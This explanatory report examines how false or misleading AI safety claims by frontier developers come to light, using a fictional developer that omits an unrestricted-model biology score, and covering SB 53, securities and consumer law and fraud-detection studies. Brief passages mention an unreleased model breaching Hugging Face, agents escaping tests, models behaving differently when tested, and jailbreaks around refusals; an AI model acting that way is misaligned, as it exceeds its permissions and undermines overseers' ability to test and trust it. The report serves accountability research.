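# How misrepresentation of safety at AI developers comes to light: employees, outside analysts, auditors and journalists

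## How AI developers make safety claims and who can check them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish claims about what their models can do, how dangerous the models might be and what precautions are in place, and they run most of the tests behind these claims themselves. Regulators, customers and investors therefore read the conclusions without seeing the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that most of the available information about developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures, some voluntary and some compulsory.

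A misrepresentation is a statement about a model's safety or capabilities, or about the developer's safety practices, that is false or that misleads by leaving something out. Some laws forbid misrepresentation, but they have little effect until somebody outside the company discovers it. Whether anybody does depends on where the company made the claim, what evidence is behind it and who has seen that evidence.

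### Where the claims appear

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Twenty companies had committed to publishing a framework by December 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve that had published one, nine of them with capability thresholds.

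Developers often revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them released since February 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anyone checking whether a company followed its framework must first find out which version applied at the time.

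A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, containing test results and safety judgements. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise. Before publishing a card, developers may also announce whether they think a model has reached a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment from internal evaluations, so at that point the public had only the company's interpretation of its own tests. According to the article, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent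 organisations to test the model before deployment.

Some incident reports go only to authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the European AI Office, and developers publish others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In it, OpenAI says that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and that it has cut its research systems off from the internet. Both claims are about conduct inside the company, so a customer could use OpenAI's products for years without seeing evidence for or against either.

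Companies also make safety statements to legislators, in hearings and letters, and to investors. Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In a draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic told investors that this possibility "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also warned that it might fail to identify capabilities it ought to restrict, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Anthropic openly acknowledges the general problem in these warnings, but they are hard to use as a check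 on the company, because no single test result could contradict a warning that it might miss something.

In principle, figures are easier to contradict. Anthropic did not state in the draft how much it spends on safety research, but earlier in September it had said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. An outsider cannot tell from that number whether the week was typical.

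### What stays inside the company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether the developer softened or withheld unfavourable findings. The evidence that would settle these questions is in test logs and transcripts, unreleased versions of the model, records of training and of how the company divided its computing power, minutes of the meetings that approved a release, and the memories of staff.

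Developers have decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A full transcript of a biology test could help someone build a weapon, and details of a model's training are commercially valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should remain confidential. But a reader of the system card can't tell whether a redaction was made to protect the public or the company.

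The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, scored fourteen developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about the measures taken against them. These scores predate California's disclosure law and the European code of practice for AI developers, so they may understate what companies publish now. A higher score would not show whether the published information was true.

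Tests of models with their refusals removed are an especially important kind of private evidence. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block dangerous answers, but these safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. A user may find a prompt that gets round the refusals (a jailbreak), or a thief may steal the model and retrain it. Several developers have therefore committed to such tests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals, and METR found similar commitments in the frameworks of Anthropic and others. A developer can thus hold two scores, one with refusals and one without, for what the public thinks of as one model.

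### An invented example: Larkfield

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield releases a model called L4. Larkfield's safety framework contains a biology threshold. The company tests the model with refusals removed, asking it 100 questions that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would need help with. It counts the model as above the threshold if it answers 60 or more usefully.

Larkfield's system card states that L4 is below the threshold, with a score of 31. The score is real, but it comes from the version that customers use, which declined many of the questions. Three weeks before the release, a Larkfield team had put the same questions to a version of L4 with its refusals trained away and its filters switched off. That version scored 72. The card does not mention the second test. If asked, Larkfield's managers would say that the graders had been too generous and that they had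 planned to repeat the test.

### Who could know about the score of 72

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who learned the facts through their work. At Larkfield, the engineer who ran the test has the logs and knows which version of L4 produced them. The biologists hired to grade the answers have seen them but may not know the model's name or the pass mark. The managers who approved the release have read, or should have read, a summary with both scores. Most other employees know no more about the test than customers do.

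AI companies limit how much most employees know about safety test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has an oversight role. Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results, with limits on highly sensitive material. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised redacted summaries to ordinary staff and fuller reports to a smaller group. So when someone says a company knew about a problem, they may mean that thirty people out of several thousand knew, of whom perhaps five could produce a document.

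An outside analyst checks a developer's claims without special access from the developer. If Larkfield has published the 100 questions, the analyst can put them to the public version of L4 and will get a score near 31, which appears to confirm the card. A successful jailbreak could show that L4 has the dangerous ability, but not whether Larkfield knew about it. If Larkfield had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an analyst could remove the refusals and repeat the hidden test independently. An analyst who tests a closed model also takes a contractual risk. Bommasani and colleagues found that many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to a ban or a lawsuit.

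Auditors and evaluators work with access that the company gives them. An auditor checks claims or conduct against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. An evaluator tests a model or studies an incident, and may not judge whether the company complied with any standard. The same organisation can be an evaluator for one model and an outside analyst for another. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership" and its evaluations of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek "No company involvement". The access can be extensive. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

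What an outside evaluator can find depends on the terms of access. An evaluator who receives L4 with its refusals removed can repeat the test and get about 72. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the European code provides for such access where it is appropriate and secure. An evaluator who receives only the customer version will get about 31 and, in good faith, endorse Larkfield's claim. An auditor with the right to see a list of every test that Larkfield ran could find the missing one without access to the model, provided the list was complete. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by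 the company only at the highest level, and they do not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

Journalists have only the access that other people give them. A reporter can piece together evidence such as a grader's recollection, an engineer's screenshot and an analyst's jailbreak, ask Larkfield for its reply, and publish to everyone at once. Bommasani and colleagues remark that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify the harms a technology causes. But those harms have victims whom a reporter can interview. The test of L4 has harmed nobody, so a reporter would have little reason to look for it unless somebody mentioned it.

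### The six steps a report must pass

For the score of 72 to change anything outside Larkfield, six things have to happen.

1. Access to the facts. Somebody must hold the score, or something from which to infer it. A developer can defeat this step without hiding anything, simply by never running the test with the refusals removed. The card would be just as wrong, and nobody at Larkfield would know it.

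2. Recognition. The person with the facts must see that they contradict a public claim. The graders may never read the system card, and the engineer may accept the managers' explanation about generous marking. Larkfield's pass mark of 60 makes this step easier than it usually is. Most real frameworks define their thresholds largely in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, and METR singles out only xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Two honest employees could look at the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model had crossed a line drawn in words.

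3. Willingness to speak. The engineer may fear for her job, or feel loyal to colleagues, or expect that nobody will listen. Statutes protect employees who make certain reports to certain recipients, and she may not know whether hers qualifies. An evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and may hope for another contract.

4. A recipient. The report needs to reach someone with the competence and the standing to use it. An internal hotline may lead back to the managers who approved the card. An agency may have no power over the subject: Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to the public, and break no law. California has since made large developers' published frameworks binding on them, which closes part of that gap in one state.

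5. Verification. The recipient must be able to confirm the report, and one person's memory of a number will seldom be enough. A log that records the date, the version of the model and the method of grading would go a long way. So would a second witness. Nobody can repeat the test without the altered version of L4, which only Larkfield has, and the recipient must also be able to judge whether the complaint about generous marking is a sound objection or an excuse.

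6. Action. A regulator demands a correction, a newspaper publishes, a large customer suspends its contract, or Larkfield amends the card under pressure. If the agency confirms everything and then files the report away, the public will go on reading 31.

A failure at any one of these steps stops the report. Even if each step succeeded four times in five, given success at the steps before it, only about 26 reports in 100 would get through all six (0.8 to the sixth power). The four in five is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has measured the real rates at AI companies. More witnesses help at some steps. A second engineer who saw the 72 makes it more likely that somebody will recognise the problem and speak, and she can corroborate the first engineer's account. But more witnesses won't get the report any further if the only agency that could receive it has no power over system cards.

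## What counts as misrepresenting safety or capabilities

The engineer who ran Larkfield's unpublished test has to compare the score of 72 with what the company told the public to tell whether it misled anyone. A misrepresentation can be false or can mislead by leaving something out, but either way it must be material, meaning that a reasonable reader would decide differently on learning the truth. If the unpublished score had been 33, the card would still have been incomplete, but no customer or regulator would have acted differently.

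Larkfield's card misleads by omission. The company's framework sets the threshold for a model with its refusals removed, so a reader who knows the framework will wrongly assume that the 31 came from such a model.

### What the definition leaves out

Suppose a software fault had marked 41 of the 72 useful answers as useless, so that the unrestricted version of L4 scored 31 and everyone at Larkfield believed the score. The public would be just as badly informed, but Larkfield would have made an honest error. It would become a misrepresentation if the company found the fault and left the card uncorrected. Carelessness, such as calling a model safe without testing it, is harder to classify. The company has no bad result to hide, but readers will assume that it tested the model, and the laws below differ on whether that is enough to make it liable.

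"We think L4's benefits outweigh its risks" is an opinion, and informed people could disagree honestly about it. An optimistic opinion becomes a misrepresentation when the company doesn't hold it, or when the statement misleads readers about the facts behind it.

Safety frameworks consist largely of promises, and a promise isn't false just because the company later breaks it. If Larkfield had meant to test every model with refusals removed, but skipped the test of L4 to meet a deadline, it would have broken a promise without misrepresenting anything, unless it then claimed to have followed the framework. If it had never intended to run the tests, the promise itself would have been a misrepresentation. Kodama and Chen explain that in California a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework, whatever it said about its compliance.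 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of such a failure, which OpenAI denies.

Companies also have no general duty to publish what they know. If Larkfield kept a model for its own use and never mentioned it, it would have made no statement that could mislead the public. Silence can count as misrepresentation when a law requires disclosure, or when the omitted fact would change the meaning of something the company has already said.

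Finally, a company that discloses a danger and goes ahead anyway has not misrepresented it. If Larkfield had published the 72 and released L4 without safeguards, it might have been reckless and broken its own framework, but it would not have misled anyone. However, a warning that a model "may" have a dangerous ability is misleading if the company's tests have already found that ability. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on similar grounds. Alphabet had warned of possible security problems when, according to the investors, it already knew of one.

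### Overstating and understating

Investors and customers pay for capability, so a developer has reason to overstate what a model can do and how safely it does it. It also has reason to understate dangerous capabilities, because they may oblige it to delay a release or add expensive safeguards.

In biology, a developer can have reason to overstate an ability to one audience and understate it to another. Larkfield might tell drug companies that its L4 model works at the level of an experienced microbiologist and tell the public that L4 can't usefully help a novice. Both claims could be true, since expert help in one task doesn't guarantee useful help in another. But anyone who sees both has reason to ask which version of the model each claim describes.

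A developer would also be misrepresenting its model if it exaggerated a danger to make the model sound powerful. This could lead a regulator to misdirect its efforts.

### Why a score with the safeguards on can mislead

A refusal and a wrong answer look the same in a simple test score, because neither earns a point. Suppose the customer version of L4 declined 57 of the 100 questions and gave useful answers to 31 of the other 43. That is 72 percent of the questions it attempted, the same rate as the unrestricted version. If the card had reported the number of refusals, a careful reader could have guessed that L4 was able to give useful answers to well over 31 of the questions.

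*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test their models both with and without safeguards and report both results. A test without safeguards estimates what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could get from the model. A test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could get, and it sets only a lower limit on the harm, since nobody can try every jailbreak. Having both results also helps a company decide what to do with a model. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, the company might safely offer it through a controlled service, but shouldn't publish its weights. If the model lacks those abilities but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, it may be safe for now, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger one.

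To show the difference, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent for knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower for knowledge, at 55 and 45 percent. Judged by compliance rates alone, o1 would belong with those two, although someone who stole or jailbroke it could get more dangerous knowledge from it. The researchers present these numbers as an illustration, and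 39 questions are too few to rank models reliably.

They also reviewed what companies had published by early 2025. OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without safeguards, while Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions without defining the term, and didn't report how the finished models performed. Meta publicly described its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that didn't specify which version it had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, which shows that a label can mislead even when a company has tried to run the right test.

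Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a company should only have to show either that a model lacks an ability or that it reliably refuses to use it. They answer that planning for stronger models and for safeguard failures requires both results. That is persuasive as a point about safety planning, but it doesn't make every report that gives only one of them a misrepresentation. A company that writes "with our safeguards on, the model scored 31" has told readers what it measured. But Larkfield used that score to answer a question about the model without safeguards.

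### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has the rule closest to Larkfield's case. It forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its safety framework. Both bans have an exception for a statement that the company made "in good faith" and that "was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable belief doesn't protect the company.

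The full act appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It counts as large any frontier developer whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of several specific things in that incident:

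- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form don't count.

Assume Larkfield is a large developer. Its lawyers could argue that L4's answers only repeated textbooks, or that help for a novice falls short of "expert-level". Those arguments might be a defense under the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. They are much weaker under the ban on false statements about the framework, because Larkfield told the public that L4 was below one of the framework's thresholds on the basis of a test the framework doesn't use.

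Larkfield also couldn't defend the omission as legally permitted. Large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments required by their frameworks, including the results. They may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Larkfield's card doesn't mention the second test, even as a redaction.

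The managers' remaining explanation is that the graders were too generous. An email sent before the release that gave reasons for doubting the marks and scheduled a new test would be some evidence of good faith. But the managers would still have to explain why it was reasonable to publish the 31 without mentioning the disputed 72. If nobody complained about the grading until a reporter called, the exception probably wouldn't apply. The act doesn't define good faith or state which side must prove it.

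According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Such a system depends on penalties for false disclosures. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that banning false statements discourages disclosure, because a company can avoid making one by not talking about catastrophic risk at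 all. This concern is fair for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but it applies less to system cards, since the act requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments.

Illinois has adopted a similar ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before most other duties in the same act, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

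### Statements to investors

Rule 10b-5 is the main American rule against securities fraud. Its text, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact". It also forbids omitting a material fact when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The deception must occur "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". That includes shares in a private company, so the rule applies when a developer sells shares to a venture fund or when employees sell theirs in a sale arranged by the company.

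The Supreme Court has added several conditions. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) it held that the defendant must have meant to deceive, not just been negligent, though lower courts also accept recklessness. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have changed the overall picture for a reasonable investor. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Court held that investors can use the rule's ban on omissions only when the omission made a statement misleading, so pure silence doesn't count.

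Suppose Larkfield sells shares a month after publishing the card. The score of 31 is a statement, and leaving out the 72 makes it misleading. The omission is probably material, because crossing the threshold could have delayed the release and the revenue from it. Larkfield might reply that the 72 was provisional. But in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a maker of cold remedies hadn't told investors about reports that its product destroyed users' sense of smell, and the Supreme Court held that such reports can be material even without statistical significance. The main dispute would be over intent, and a summary showing both scores and signed by a manager would be strong evidence of it. Only people who had bought or sold shares could bring a private suit, and the people most at risk from a pathogen are unlikely to be among them.

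Larkfield might instead have written, "We believe L4 is below our biology threshold." The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that an opinion can be actionable in three situations:

- the company doesn't actually hold it;
- it contains a false statement of fact; or
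- the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

The Court was interpreting section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements companies file before selling shares to the public. Section 11 doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive. Several appeals courts have since applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

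Larkfield's managers may sincerely believe that L4 is below the threshold, so the case would depend on the facts Larkfield omitted. The Court warned that a company needn't disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, and Larkfield would say that the 72 was one such fact. Investors' better answer is that they would expect the opinion to rest on the test in Larkfield's framework, which Larkfield had run and L4 had failed.

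### Statements to customers and to European regulators

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that called an untested model safe could be liable even if it had hidden nothing.

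Under these rules the card is likely to mislead, and the managers' sincerity is no defence. The difficulty is showing materiality, because someone who pays for L4 to draft emails takes on no extra risk if a stranger could use it to make a pathogen. A hospital or university choosing a supplier might care, which would help the agency, but consumer law works best when the danger falls on the buyer. The Florida Attorney General made that kind of claim under state law in 2026, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI has responded to suits by several states by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

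State consumer laws can also cover claims about a developer's conduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general has sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping its tests while assuring the public that it ran the tests under strict controls. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

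The European Union's AI Act has a narrower rule against false information, with much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million for most companies, for false answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

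Larkfield's card alone wouldn't break the rule in Article 101, because it isn't a reply to a request. If the Commission asked for all of Larkfield's biology results and received only the 31, the answer would be incomplete, and Larkfield could be fined even if the omission was only negligent. On turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Europe's separate duty to evaluate models might also cover the conduct behind the card. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

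### Two hard cases

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scored too high for the benchmark to measure further improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Models play it through a harness, which is software that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the day of the launch, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game, and 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies.

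OpenAI's claim is true for only one of the two harnesses. A customer who planned to run Astra with different software would want to know that, so the difference could be material. Still, this is a weak case of misrepresentation. The foundation measured the 99.9 percent score itself and published both scores at once, and OpenAI can fairly claim to have built the combination of Astra and OpenAI's memory features. The case would be much more serious if only OpenAI had known about the 62.7 percent score. California's ban wouldn't apply in any case, since a score on puzzles isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

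The enzyme case depends on disputed facts. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic had credited its model Claude with a part in the discovery. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

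Anthropic claimed that Claude "helped", which could be true on either account. But readers will take a discovery to mean that the model contributed something scientists didn't already have. If Claude reached the result without using the group's findings, the claim stands, although the group may deserve credit for finding it first. If the findings did shape Claude's answer and Anthropic didn't know, the company made an honest error and should correct it. It would have misrepresented Claude's ability only if it knew where the idea came from and left that out. The Copenhagen group can document when it made its findings, but Anthropic holds most of the records of what Claude was given and what Anthropic's staff knew.

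### How the SEC's "AI-washing" cases differ

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces Rule 10b-5, has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI-washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were completing them by hand.

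The SEC brought no AI-washing cases in the first half of 2026 and then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One concerned a supposed trading platform that claimed its AI signals were "98 percent" accurate. The SEC alleges that it never made a trade. Another concerned trading bots that the SEC alleges did not exist. In the third, GenesisAI, a start-up with a marketplace for AI models, settled charges that it had invented a customer waiting list and misled investors about its revenue and value.

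Most of these cases are about whether a product existed or did what the company said it did. An investigator can settle that with trading records, payrolls or a list of customers, and investors who have lost money have a reason to complain. A frontier developer's model clearly exists, so the dispute is over what it could do with its safeguards removed, measured against a threshold that the company wrote itself. The deception may also harm nobody until someone misuses the model. The SEC's record against AI-washing is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a card like Larkfield's. The closer precedents are cases like *Matrixx*, in which a company with a real product kept quiet about evidence that the product was dangerous.

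## Who exposed past corporate deceptions, and how long it took

Corporate fraud has a much longer record than false claims about AI safety, and economists have studied how it comes to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed each alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

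Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought under federal securities law. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a large company's share price drops, so the list should contain nearly every serious fraud, along with many groundless accusations. To remove the groundless ones, the researchers first kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that a judge had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned wrongdoing by outsiders such as underwriters. Finally, they removed 14 cases that the company seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity. The remaining 216 include Enron and WorldCom. Almost all the companies settled without admitting guilt, so some of these cases may have been gross negligence or even mistakes.

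For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find who had started the chain of events that exposed the deception. A research assistant and at least one of the three researchers judged every case independently, and the researchers reviewed them all again a year later. They credited a newspaper only if it had uncovered the story itself, and they did not credit insiders who came forward when a scandal was already breaking. They therefore credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice-president often called the company's whistleblower.

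Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they often hide their role in exposing a company. The researchers reassigned a case to them if bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. That rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, so most of their cases are inferred from trading data.

The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues divide the other 152 as follows. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

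| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Customers or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
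| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Each group found less than a fifth of the frauds. Auditors and the SEC, who are legally expected to catch false accounts, together found 26, the same number as employees. Industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration found more than the SEC, although financial fraud wasn't their job, because they came across it while inspecting companies for other reasons. Journalists mattered most in the biggest cases, probably because a scoop about a small company does little for a reporter's career.

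In an earlier version of the paper, from 2007, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19 percent, industry regulators with 16 percent and auditors with 14 percent. They used 230 cases, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007). Some of the difference from the later figures probably comes from the 14 cases that the researchers dropped.

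Employees had the best access to the facts and suffered the most for using it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different work. Auditors also had little to gain from exposing fraud. Half of those who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way. The first group includes only 16 auditors, but the incentive to stay silent is clear enough, and experiments on auditors' independence have since tested it directly. Journalists who broke a fraud story, by contrast, had somewhat better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar jobs.

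Some employees could also expect money under the False Claims Act, which can award people who report fraud against the federal government 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). The gap is unlikely to be chance, and it remained when the researchers allowed for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. The awards did not seem to attract false accusations either. In health care, 37 percent of the suits were dismissed or settled for small sums, compared with 58 percent in other industries.

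Still, seven cases are weak evidence for a policy. The comparison is also between industries, and health care may differ in other ways. For example, many clerks and nurses see the bills that a fraudulent hospital sends. Studies of later award programmes are better evidence of how money affects whether people report fraud.

### How many frauds nobody exposes

A list of exposed frauds can't show how many others stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. After the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to take on a company hiding a similar fraud. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for such companies.

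One study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's fall, so the extra scrutiny that followed couldn't have deterred these frauds.

The rate at which frauds come to light is the rate at which companies commit them multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose that Andersen's clients had been as honest as everyone else's, and that the scrutiny after 2001 exposed every fraud among them. Then:

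*normal chance of detection = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients*

Auditors exposed 21 of the frauds. The published ratio implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients (2.0 percent of those clients) and 14 at other companies (0.58 percent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.29. The same calculation for 168 corrections of misstated accounts, excluding clerical errors, gives 0.34. The paper's best estimate, which combines the two, is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. This means that only about one fraud in three would come to light in normal times. On average, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing by 0.33 gives the paper's estimate that about 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud in any year.

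The calculation depends on both assumptions. If Andersen's clients had been less honest than other companies, the method would overstate the amount of hidden fraud. The researchers looked for signs of this in eight measures covering 1998 to 2000 and found none, and by 2004 to 2006 exposed frauds were no longer significantly more common among former Andersen clients than among other companies. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at these clients is almost certainly false, but this error would make the method understate hidden fraud, because the normal chance of detection would then be below one in three.

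When applied to corrected accounts, the method may also count some disagreements between auditors as hidden misstatements, because a nervous new auditor might insist on correcting figures that another competent auditor would have accepted. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is less likely to have this problem, but it depends on very few cases.

### Two kinds of delay

A deception can last because nobody outside the company knows about it, or because somebody reports it and nobody acts. The detection delay runs from the start of a deception to its public exposure. The response delay runs from when an authority first receives a credible warning to when it acts. Five well-known cases show how much these delays can differ.

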